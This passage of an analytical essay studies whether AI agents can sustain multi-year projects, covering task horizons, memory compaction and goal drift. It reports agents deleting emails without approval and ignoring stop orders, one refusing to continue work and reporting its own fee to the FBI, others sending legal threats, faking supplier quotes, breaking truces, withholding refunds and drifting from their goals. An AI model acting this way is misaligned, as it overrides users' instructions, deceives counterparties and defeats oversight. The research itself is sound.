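| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can roughly estimate a horizon for real work from these figures. If we treat all tasks in each band as having the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours), a log-logistic curve through the October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, slightly more slowly than on METR's tasks. But two points are a weak basis for a curve, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate.

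The results look worse at 80% reliability, where the horizon on the same two curves rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Both values are far below the shortest tasks in the table, so they are even less certain than the 50% figures, but they are close to what the writer Ramez Naam found by a different method. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with those that benchmarks would suggest. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, into a METR-style horizon. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

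The conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on September 1. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trends.

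His comparison shows that benchmark horizons do not transfer directly to research work, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The 26.7 hours come from a conversion, not a METR measurement, and lie in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Critics have also objected that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal, because people have already completed most of METR's tasks, whereas a research idea may not work. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would not exceed 80% success.

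Agents' success rates also vary widely between kinds of work within a single company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. An agent that has to do both in one project will get stuck on the harder part.

In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. But they said Codex had helped generate key training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

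The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real paid freelance jobs and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. More recently, Anthropic reported that in testing before release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The insurance project is also a migration, but Anthropic's engineers worked alongside the models, so this example does not show how far the models would get alone.

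Some of these failures, such as designing a useless test or picking the wrong measure of success, have little to do with coherence. A slowed agent could keep perfect notes for ten years and still make these mistakes. Weak judgment reduces the useful work an agent gets out of each token, but it affects a fast agent in the same way. It would make a rate cap more restrictive only if the agent needed time to learn from its mistakes, or people needed time to correct it.

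### If the trend continued

A horizon of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, which would take 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling. It would have to double between nine and ten times to match the slowed agent's annual output, about 12,500 hours of human work. The table shows how long each would take at several rates of growth. These figures illustrate what the rates imply and are not forecasts.

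| Starting horizon and doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 12,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 3.6 months (recent pace) | 25 | 35 |
| 16 hours, 4 months (Newsroom America) | 28 | 38 |
| 16 hours, 135 days (2025) | 31 | 43 |
| 16 hours, 210 days (long run) | 48 | 66 |
| 2.2 hours, 5 months (rough estimate from OpenAI's tasks) | 49 | 62 |

Even in the slowest rows of the table, the length of task agents can finish matches the slowed agent's yearly output in about five and a half years. Starting at 2.2 hours instead of 16 adds fewer than three doublings. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would therefore delay long projects, but a gap that keeps widening, as Naam expects, could delay them much longer.

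An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. A 2,000-hour project comes to about 50 million tokens, so each attempt would take the slowed agent 58 days. If attempts were independent, it would need two on average, or about four months, provided that someone could tell a failed attempt from a successful one. The 80% horizon is roughly a quarter to a third of the 50% horizon, so at the recent pace it would reach 2,000 hours about six or seven months later. The 99% horizon would take longer still, but how much longer depends on the shape of the hazard curve, which is disputed.

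Several things could slow the growth. Some of the recent speed-up may come from companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do quickly only while it is a small part of their spending. Longer tasks also take longer to practise on. A model can attempt a one-hour coding problem thousands of times in training, but feedback on a year-long project takes a year to arrive, and a rate cap that also applied in training would lengthen that wait.

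Growth could also speed up, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check this properly, because METR did not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

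### Whether a cap on training would stop it

A government that capped how fast AI systems run might also cap how much computation goes into training them, as Aguirre proposes. The training cap would stop horizons from growing through larger training runs, but they could still grow as developers find better algorithms that get more out of the same computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation.

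A simple model by Cotra helps to show what a cap would leave untouched. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as effective compute C, which is the product of training compute T and a multiplier A that stands for all algorithmic improvements so far:

C = A × T

A training cap fixes T, but A can keep growing. With T constant and A rising sixfold a year, effective compute still rises sixfold a year. Cotra then supposes that the growth rate of A depends equally on research labour L and on the computation E available for experiments:

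growth rate of A ∝ √(L × E)

Under this formula, cutting the computation for experiments (E) to a quarter halves the rate of algorithmic progress, and quadrupling research labour (L) restores it. She roughly estimates that AI assistance already gives Anthropic about ten times the research labour it would otherwise have. A limit on the size of single training runs would not change L or E. A limit on a company's total computation would reduce E. A rate cap on the agents that do the research would reduce L, so it could indirectly slow the growth of horizons.

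Nobody knows exactly how effective compute translates into task horizons, but a simple assumption gives a rough estimate of the delay. If algorithms account for three quarters of the present exponential growth and continue to improve at the same pace after training compute stops growing, the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 4.8 months. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, then takes 33 months instead of 25. If algorithms account for only half of the growth, it takes 50 months. In these two cases, the cap on training compute delays year-long tasks by about 8 and 25 months but does not rule them out.

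But algorithmic progress might not continue at the same pace. Developers achieved the sixfold gains while their computing power was also growing, and some methods may work only in training runs larger than a cap would allow. Cotra also points out that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so research labour has to keep growing to sustain the pace. A strict cap on all computation, including experiments, could therefore slow the growth considerably. Developers could still improve the harness around a finished model, including how the model stores and retrieves what it has learned about a project.

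## How agents remember, and what they lose

On the first day of the insurance project, the client tells the agent to copy any bug it finds in the old program and to ask before fixing it. This one-sentence instruction still applies in the third year, but nobody could work it out from the finished code. Whether the agent still follows it then depends largely on where the harness keeps it. *The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, lists three places where information can persist: word for word in the context window, in a store outside the model, or in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In practice, harnesses also rely on summaries, and they use outside stores either by loading the same file every time or by searching for whatever seems relevant.

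### The context window

At first the client's sentence is in the context window, so the model receives it word for word at every step. The model may still overlook it among the other text.

Older models missed a lot in long inputs. Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for its July 2025 report *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. By March 2026 three companies offered windows of a million tokens, but their models differed widely in how well they used them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores on a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks for one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% with a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% with between half a million and a million. GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 96.3% in that last range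 on OpenAI's eight-needle test, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. A current model would very probably find the client's sentence if it is still in the window.

For an agent, finding a sentence in a text is much easier than keeping track of a project. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates recall, where the answer is stated in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to work it out from a long series of changes. In one task, the model follows balls under cups as someone swaps the cups. In others, it counts coins in piles, keeps a list of open buy and sell orders, or gives the final version of a few lines of code after many edits. Each change is simple, but missing one can make the answer wrong.

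With inputs of 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored close to the maximum on recall, but on the tasks with cups, coins and orders they often did no better than naive strategies such as guessing. The researchers had told the models not to use code, to test what they could do unaided. An agent on the insurance project would open a file to see what it contains now, so this weakness matters mainly for things that no file records, such as which of the client's conflicting requests still applies.

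The window also fills up quickly. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2 in its profile *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Either window holds little more than a day of the slowed agent's own output, so on a project of several years the agent has to rely on other kinds of memory.

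### Compaction

Most harnesses compact the history when the window is 90 to 95% full. The client's sentence then survives only if the summary includes it.

In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ran commands on the email inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction as a result. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows her ordering it to stop three times while it kept running commands. Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the case as an attempt to delete her emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that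 the agent deleted a huge chunk of them. The lost instruction would explain why the agent started without her approval, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Two of those (8%) ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Most of the harm therefore came from losing the instruction, though the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it was present.

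The same researchers inserted 15 instructions of this kind into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. That figure is probably too low for the insurance project, because most of the models writing the summaries were small, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations stitched together with the instruction placed at the start. But length clearly mattered, since summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the instructions on one of the datasets.

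Stronger models do better, but they lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran frontier models on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The prompt sets three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted the models to include constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a dropped rule does not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

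If every summary were as likely to lose a rule as the first one, the tenth would have left out an average of 2.9 of the three rules instead of 1.93. The chance of losing a rule must therefore differ between rules or between models. The GPT models compacted often, so they probably make up more of the late summaries. They also lost more rules than Opus did, so the later averages may exaggerate the decline.

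The insurance project would still involve far more compactions than any of these tests. With a million-token window, the slowed agent would reach its thirtieth compaction after five weeks and pass its nine hundredth within three years. For the client's sentence to have a 50% chance of surviving 900 summaries, each summary could have at most about a 1 in 1,300 chance of losing it, and none of the models tested came close to that rate.

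The agents' work survived compaction much better than the rules did. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are a weak test of compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk. An agent that forgets what it has built can read its own files, but the files do not contain the rules.

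They also collected 269 instructions that users had given a coding agent before a compaction in 44 real sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The client's sentence about bugs is the kind of instruction that summaries lose most often.

Losing a rule does not always change what an agent does. In the ProgramBench runs, the agents that broke the rules had started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. A high benchmark score is also weak evidence that an agent is following its instructions, because the score may hold steady even as the agent loses the rules.

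These losses come with each summary, so a rate cap does not make them more frequent per unit of work. An agent would reach its first compaction after 28 hours under the cap, or after 2.7 hours at the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, but it would have done the same amount of work in both cases.

### Notes and files

A harness can avoid most of this by keeping standing instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that copies such instructions into a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. It kept over 90% of them, and the models then followed the instructions in 93 to 96% of tests. As long as the harness copies the list unchanged, the main risk is that the extractor misses an instruction. That risk does not grow with every compaction, so such a list suits a three-year project much better than a summary does.

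Coding agents have a simpler version, an instruction file that the harness loads into every new window. In *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, rulestack compacted sessions in Anthropic's coding agent eight times. The main instruction file came back every time, but the text of a skill, a set of instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of job, was missing twice. Eight trials are too few to rule out rare failures, but reloading the file should be far more dependable than a summary because ordinary software does it. If the client's sentence is in that file on day one, it will probably still be there in year three, unless the agent or someone else edits it out.

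Most of what an agent learns during a project is less clear-cut than a rule. In the launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can therefore keep notes across context windows without repeatedly compressing them into one summary. The model can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes.

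Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a code editor, has its Composer model summarise its work during reinforcement learning, so that the model is trained to continue from its own summaries. Anthropic lets developers clear old tool results from the context window, and reports that this alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

The harness can greatly affect how well the same model performs. Willison cites a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on an ARC-AGI test with OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7% and cost more to run. The harnesses may differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

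Saving the full history is not enough by itself. Salle and colleagues saved everything to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this did not raise scores for any model. An agent can also be unable to read the file. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes playing out a thriller with Claude models over more than six thousand messages. After one compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 had only a short summary and its own notes, and it filled a gap in the story with a wrong guess. The app normally stores the older text in a file, but when the model tried to look it up, it reported getting only "content redacted". The player had to retell the missing events so that the model could write them down.

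A slowed agent has an extra reason to read selectively. A model on ordinary hardware reads text much faster than it writes, because the hardware can process many input tokens at once, but a cap on FLOP per second removes that advantage. Loading 50,000 tokens of notes takes the slowed agent 83 minutes, or about 5% of the time it takes to fill a million-token window. The agent could reasonably do that once per window, but rereading a year of its own output would take another year.

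### Searching a store

Most large memory stores therefore work by search. Typically the software turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's current question, and returns the few notes whose numbers are closest to the question's.

A search of the notes could easily miss the client's instruction about bugs. Suppose that in the second year the agent finds that the old program rounds some payments wrongly. It searches for notes on rounding and gets several, but not the client's instruction, which doesn't mention rounding or payments. The instruction is still in the store, word for word, but the agent has no sign that it has missed anything. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which an agent booking a flight retrieves steps for booking a hotel, because the two jobs look alike.

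Most older memory benchmarks test recall by asking questions about past conversations. MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether an agent can use its memory to continue a job in which earlier choices limit later ones. Its tasks are buying sets of products that have to go together, planning a trip for a group with linked preferences, answering a complex question through smaller searches, and proving a result in mathematics or physics from earlier results. In *Beyond Semantic Organization*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own system, MAGE, with six existing retrieval and memory systems and with keeping the whole history in the context window. All of them ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table shows how often the agent completed the whole task.

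| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the window | 33% | 5% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Six retrieval and memory systems | 11–21% | 0–10% | 30–42% | 40–45% | 55–65% |
| MAGE | 39% | 15% | 57% | 43% | 65% |

In mathematics and physics, looking things up worked about as well as keeping everything. A proof needs only a few explicitly stated earlier results, so finding them is close to recall. In shopping and web search, all six systems did worse than the plain history. In one shopping task, one system retrieved only the details of the second product. Another retrieved the agent's browsing for the fourth product but not the item it bought. Neither retrieved the fact that this item contained gold, and the agents chose a unicorn-themed product that did not go with it. The memory stores held relevant facts but did not give the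 agents the current state of the task.

MAGE organises memory by the course of the work instead of by similarity. It records every action and its result in order, and when the agent finishes part of the job, it replaces the details with a summary. A language model checks each summary against the record before the agent relies on it. If the check finds an error, the agent goes back to an earlier point and takes a different branch, so the faulty part no longer affects later decisions. The agent sees the summaries on its current branch, its most recent steps in full, and brief hints from branches it has abandoned.

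MAGE did better than keeping the full history in shopping, travel and web search, while using 33 to 71% fewer tokens. But Chen and colleagues tested their own system, and the runs averaged only 82 to 237 steps, while the slowed agent would take over 300,000 steps a year. MAGE's success rates are also low for a job in which every part has to be right. Its agents got 78% of the individual purchases right but completed only 39% of the full sets.

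### How a wrong note spreads

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Suppose the client approves a fix for one rounding bug, and the agent writes down that the client has approved rounding fixes. The conversation then drops out of the context window. A week later the agent reads the note, can't check it against the conversation, and changes rounding in four other places. It writes tests that expect the changed figures and adds a note that rounding is finished. A search for "rounding" now returns several consistent entries, although they all stem from the same overly broad note.

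A wrong note enters every context window that loads it, while a slip made within a window disappears with that window unless a summary or a file repeats it. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), cites research in which letting a memory store grow without limit made agents perform worse, because errors spread through it and spoiled later learning. The survey adds that outdated entries often give no sign of being wrong and still look relevant to a search, which becomes a bigger problem when a project takes years.

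Removing the check on summaries from MAGE lowered success from 39% to 33% in shopping and from 15% to 10% in travel planning, which gives an idea of how much bad notes hurt performance. The full system caught some mistakes but did not always fix them. In the travel tasks, the agent corrected about 67% of errors after returning to an earlier point.

Whether wrong notes pile up over years depends on how quickly the agent finds them. If it writes n notes per window, a fraction e of them are wrong, and it has a chance c of finding and removing any given wrong note in each window, the number of wrong notes levels off at

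n × e / c

For example, if the slowed agent writes 20 notes per window and 1% of them are wrong, it adds about 63 wrong notes a year. If it never removes any, it will have about 190 after three years. If it has a 1% chance of catching each one in any given window, the number levels off at around 20. These inputs are invented, and the formula leaves out how one wrong note leads to others. But it shows that even infrequent checking can keep the errors from growing without limit, provided the agent has something reliable to check against. For the rounding note, that would be the client's original message, which the harness should have kept.

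### Learning in the weights

Finally, a developer could store the client's instruction in the model itself by training it on many examples in which an agent finds a bug, leaves it in place and asks. The model would then tend to do the same without having to read the instruction. But nobody could look up the instruction in the weights, or delete it if the client changed their mind, and the model might also leave bugs in place for clients who want them fixed.

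Later training could also erase it, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a model on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys work on the problem. In one study, models of one to seven billion parameters lost knowledge and reasoning ability as they trained on one set of instructions after another, and the larger ones lost more. In another, models became worse at following instructions and behaving safely. Some of the damage is recoverable. Mixing a small amount of old data into the new training nearly eliminated forgetting in models of up to ten billion parameters, and reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples.

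Researchers disagree about whether agents need this kind of learning for long projects. Some argue that an agent cannot build up skill without changing its weights, because much of skill can't be captured in notes. A programmer who has spent a year in the insurer's old code can often guess where a special case is hidden, but might struggle to write down how. An agent that starts each window from notes may know everything it wrote down and still be no better than a newcomer at guessing where to look.

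The other half of the LEAPS benchmark offers some support for this. Yen and colleagues gave models long records of examples, such as a chess player's past games, and asked them to predict what came next. More examples should make this easier, but while performance sometimes improved at moderate lengths, it declined at long ones, and many leading models barely beat naive strategies. If models learn so little from the examples in their context windows, larger windows will not replace practice.

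ActiveMem's results partly support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, on household tasks in a text-based world. It succeeded at 19% of them without help, 33 to 41% with three retrieval memories, and 55% after reinforcement learning had changed its weights. But training on fixed examples, which also changed the weights, brought it to only 32%, less than any of the three memories. The best result, 73%, came from ActiveMem, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small separate controller to manage its memory. So learning helped a great deal, but it did not have to happen in the main model. A model this small may also use written notes much less well than a frontier model would.

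The opposing view is that notes, tools and larger windows are enough. Hou and colleagues describe a shift in research from changing a model's weights to improving the harness around it, including libraries of reusable skills that agents write for themselves. The insurance agent could write a program to compare the old and new software, then run it after any number of compactions without remembering how the comparison works. Written skills are also easier to inspect and correct than weights. Long-context recall rose during 2026 from 36.6% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that models may come to use their notes much better without any training during a project.

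There is a strong case for keeping facts and instructions, such as the client's sentence, in a file. But the LEAPS results suggest that written records are still a poor substitute for judgment that comes with practice. Unlike an agent that loses coherence, one that never gains skill keeps adding to its total work for as long as it runs. In the formula W = r × t × u, its useful work per token, u, stays flat instead of rising. The lack of learning would limit total work only if part of the project required a skill that the agent lacked at the start and could not get from notes.

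A rate cap could make learning in the weights very slow. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text. If the cap also covered training, a slowed agent would need three years to train once on everything it had written in a year. Training on a carefully chosen 1% of that text would take 11 days. The operator could also replace the model with a newer one that a developer had trained elsewhere, and give it the same files.

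## Goal drift and breakdown in long runs

Good notes tell an agent what it was asked to do and how far it has got, but they can't make it keep going in the right direction. It may start to pursue a different goal, known as goal drift. It may keep the goal but abandon the plan. Or it may misread its situation and shut the project down, for example because it wrongly concludes that the insurer has cancelled the contract.

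These failures need different remedies, because reminding an agent of its goal may correct drift but does nothing if the agent has concluded that the project is over.

In their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that never recovered from a misreading. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent still had the right goal, and its mistake was sending the message to the wrong person.

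### Vending-Bench

The best-known test of this kind of failure is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson chose a job in which every step is easy so that failures would mostly reflect a loss of coherence over time. They founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in long-running businesses.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks up wholesalers, orders products from them by email and sets prices. A second agent stands in for a person on site, stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula works out each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the range of products. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store notes in three kinds of database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or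 earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth in cash and unsold stock.

Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once, for five hours, without preparation. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went off course, and on average every model stopped selling before the run was over, with Sonnet stopping around day 102.

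The breakdowns usually started when a supplier confirmed a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, which produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee was still being charged and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini began with the same delivery mistake and later wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, for about 1,300 messages.

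Some agents abandoned a plan that had been working. Even in its best run, o3-mini went through stretches of only moving on to the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. GPT-4o mini did not sell more when the daily fee was removed, and it often just waited for the next day.

Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early and spent hundreds of messages writing complaints and stories about itself. Eventually it noticed that an old delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

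A full context window does not explain these failures. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the 30,000-token window filled was only 0.17, though nine averages are not much data. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after the window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one. Once the window was full, the harness dropped old messages every day. This forgetting may have contributed to the later breakdowns, but it can't explain those that came before the window filled.

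Most runs used about 25 million tokens. At 10 tokens per second, the slowed agent would need 23 days for 20 million tokens and 29 days for 25 million. These times are probably too high, because 2,000 messages can't contain that much new text. The total must include the history that the harness resent at every step, which takes much less computation with caching. Even if all 25 million tokens were new, spreading them over the 222 simulated days that o3-mini reached would require only 1.3 tokens per second, so the slowed agent could run a real vending machine without falling behind. It would also misread the same deliveries as a fast agent, at the same points in the work.

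### Business simulations with 2026 models

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times as much as Opus 4.6 made.

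Newer models have also found dubious ways to make money. In a version where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Conduct does not improve steadily with each new model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of deceptive tactics that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. These agents were told to make as much money as possible, and they did not drift from that goal, but they ignored limits that a human manager would probably have taken for granted.

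*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation, shows how an agent can keep a business running while continuing to make poor decisions. The agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan, a shared warehouse and 1,372 products to choose from. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent has a notebook that survives compaction. The study ran each of five models three times and compared them with a simple program that follows fixed rules for restocking and pricing.

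| Operator | Net assets at the end (thousand yuan) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 |

All 15 runs made a profit, a big improvement on the bankruptcies of 2025, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule-based program. DeepSeek's agent made 30% more tool calls than that program and ended with over a third less money. In one run, DeepSeek's agent paid for a visit to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before, and added four items.

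The agents also repeated mistakes they had already corrected. On day 163, GLM's agent tried to send more units of a product to its machines than the warehouse held, got an error and fixed the order. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way. A Kimi agent bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times, including some that had not sold in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one product in the warehouse when it ordered 80 more.

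In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that the agents may not have become worse at the job, because stock levels and outside conditions also changed. Still, the results show that months of feedback did not reliably make the agents better at it, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn little from examples in their context.

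### Real shops

Andon Labs has also let agents run real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and took customer requests over Slack. People handled physical jobs such as restocking, for a fee.

In Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs describes as Andon Labs' collaboration with Anthropic, Claude misread its own situation, telling customers to expect a personal visit and describing the blazer and tie it would wear. It also dropped commitments. TechRadar reports that it promised refunds and never paid them.

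Failures in later trials cost more. A newspaper gave two agents a starting balance of $1,000 and had one run a kiosk in its offices while the other acted as chief executive. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. In Stockholm, a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

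These are single cases, and nobody can rerun them to find out whether the model, the customers or bad luck was to blame. Real customers can also talk an agent into things, so a loss does not necessarily mean the agent lost track of its goal. According to ZenML, Andon Labs is trying to get around this with "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation so that researchers can run the same situation many times.

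### Experiments on goal drift

In a business it is hard to tell whether an agent has changed its goal or is just bad at the job. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, distinguished these cases with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter it buys and sells shares. No share serves both this goal and the rival goal of maximising profit, so its trades show which goal it is pursuing.

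The researchers pressured the agent with news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors, none of which directly told it to change its goal. They measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted when the goal was stated plainly. When the goal was profit, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

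That wording worked much less well when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the instructions told it to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then cut emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted in the second. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the first phase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed its instructions almost completely after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents drifted mostly through inaction, buying the right new shares but failing to sell the old ones.

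To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, even though the original instructions were just as far back in the context. When the researchers instead filled the first phase with meaningless replies in the agent's name, drift increased. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, not only losing track of distant instructions. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. It resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

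### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, none drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

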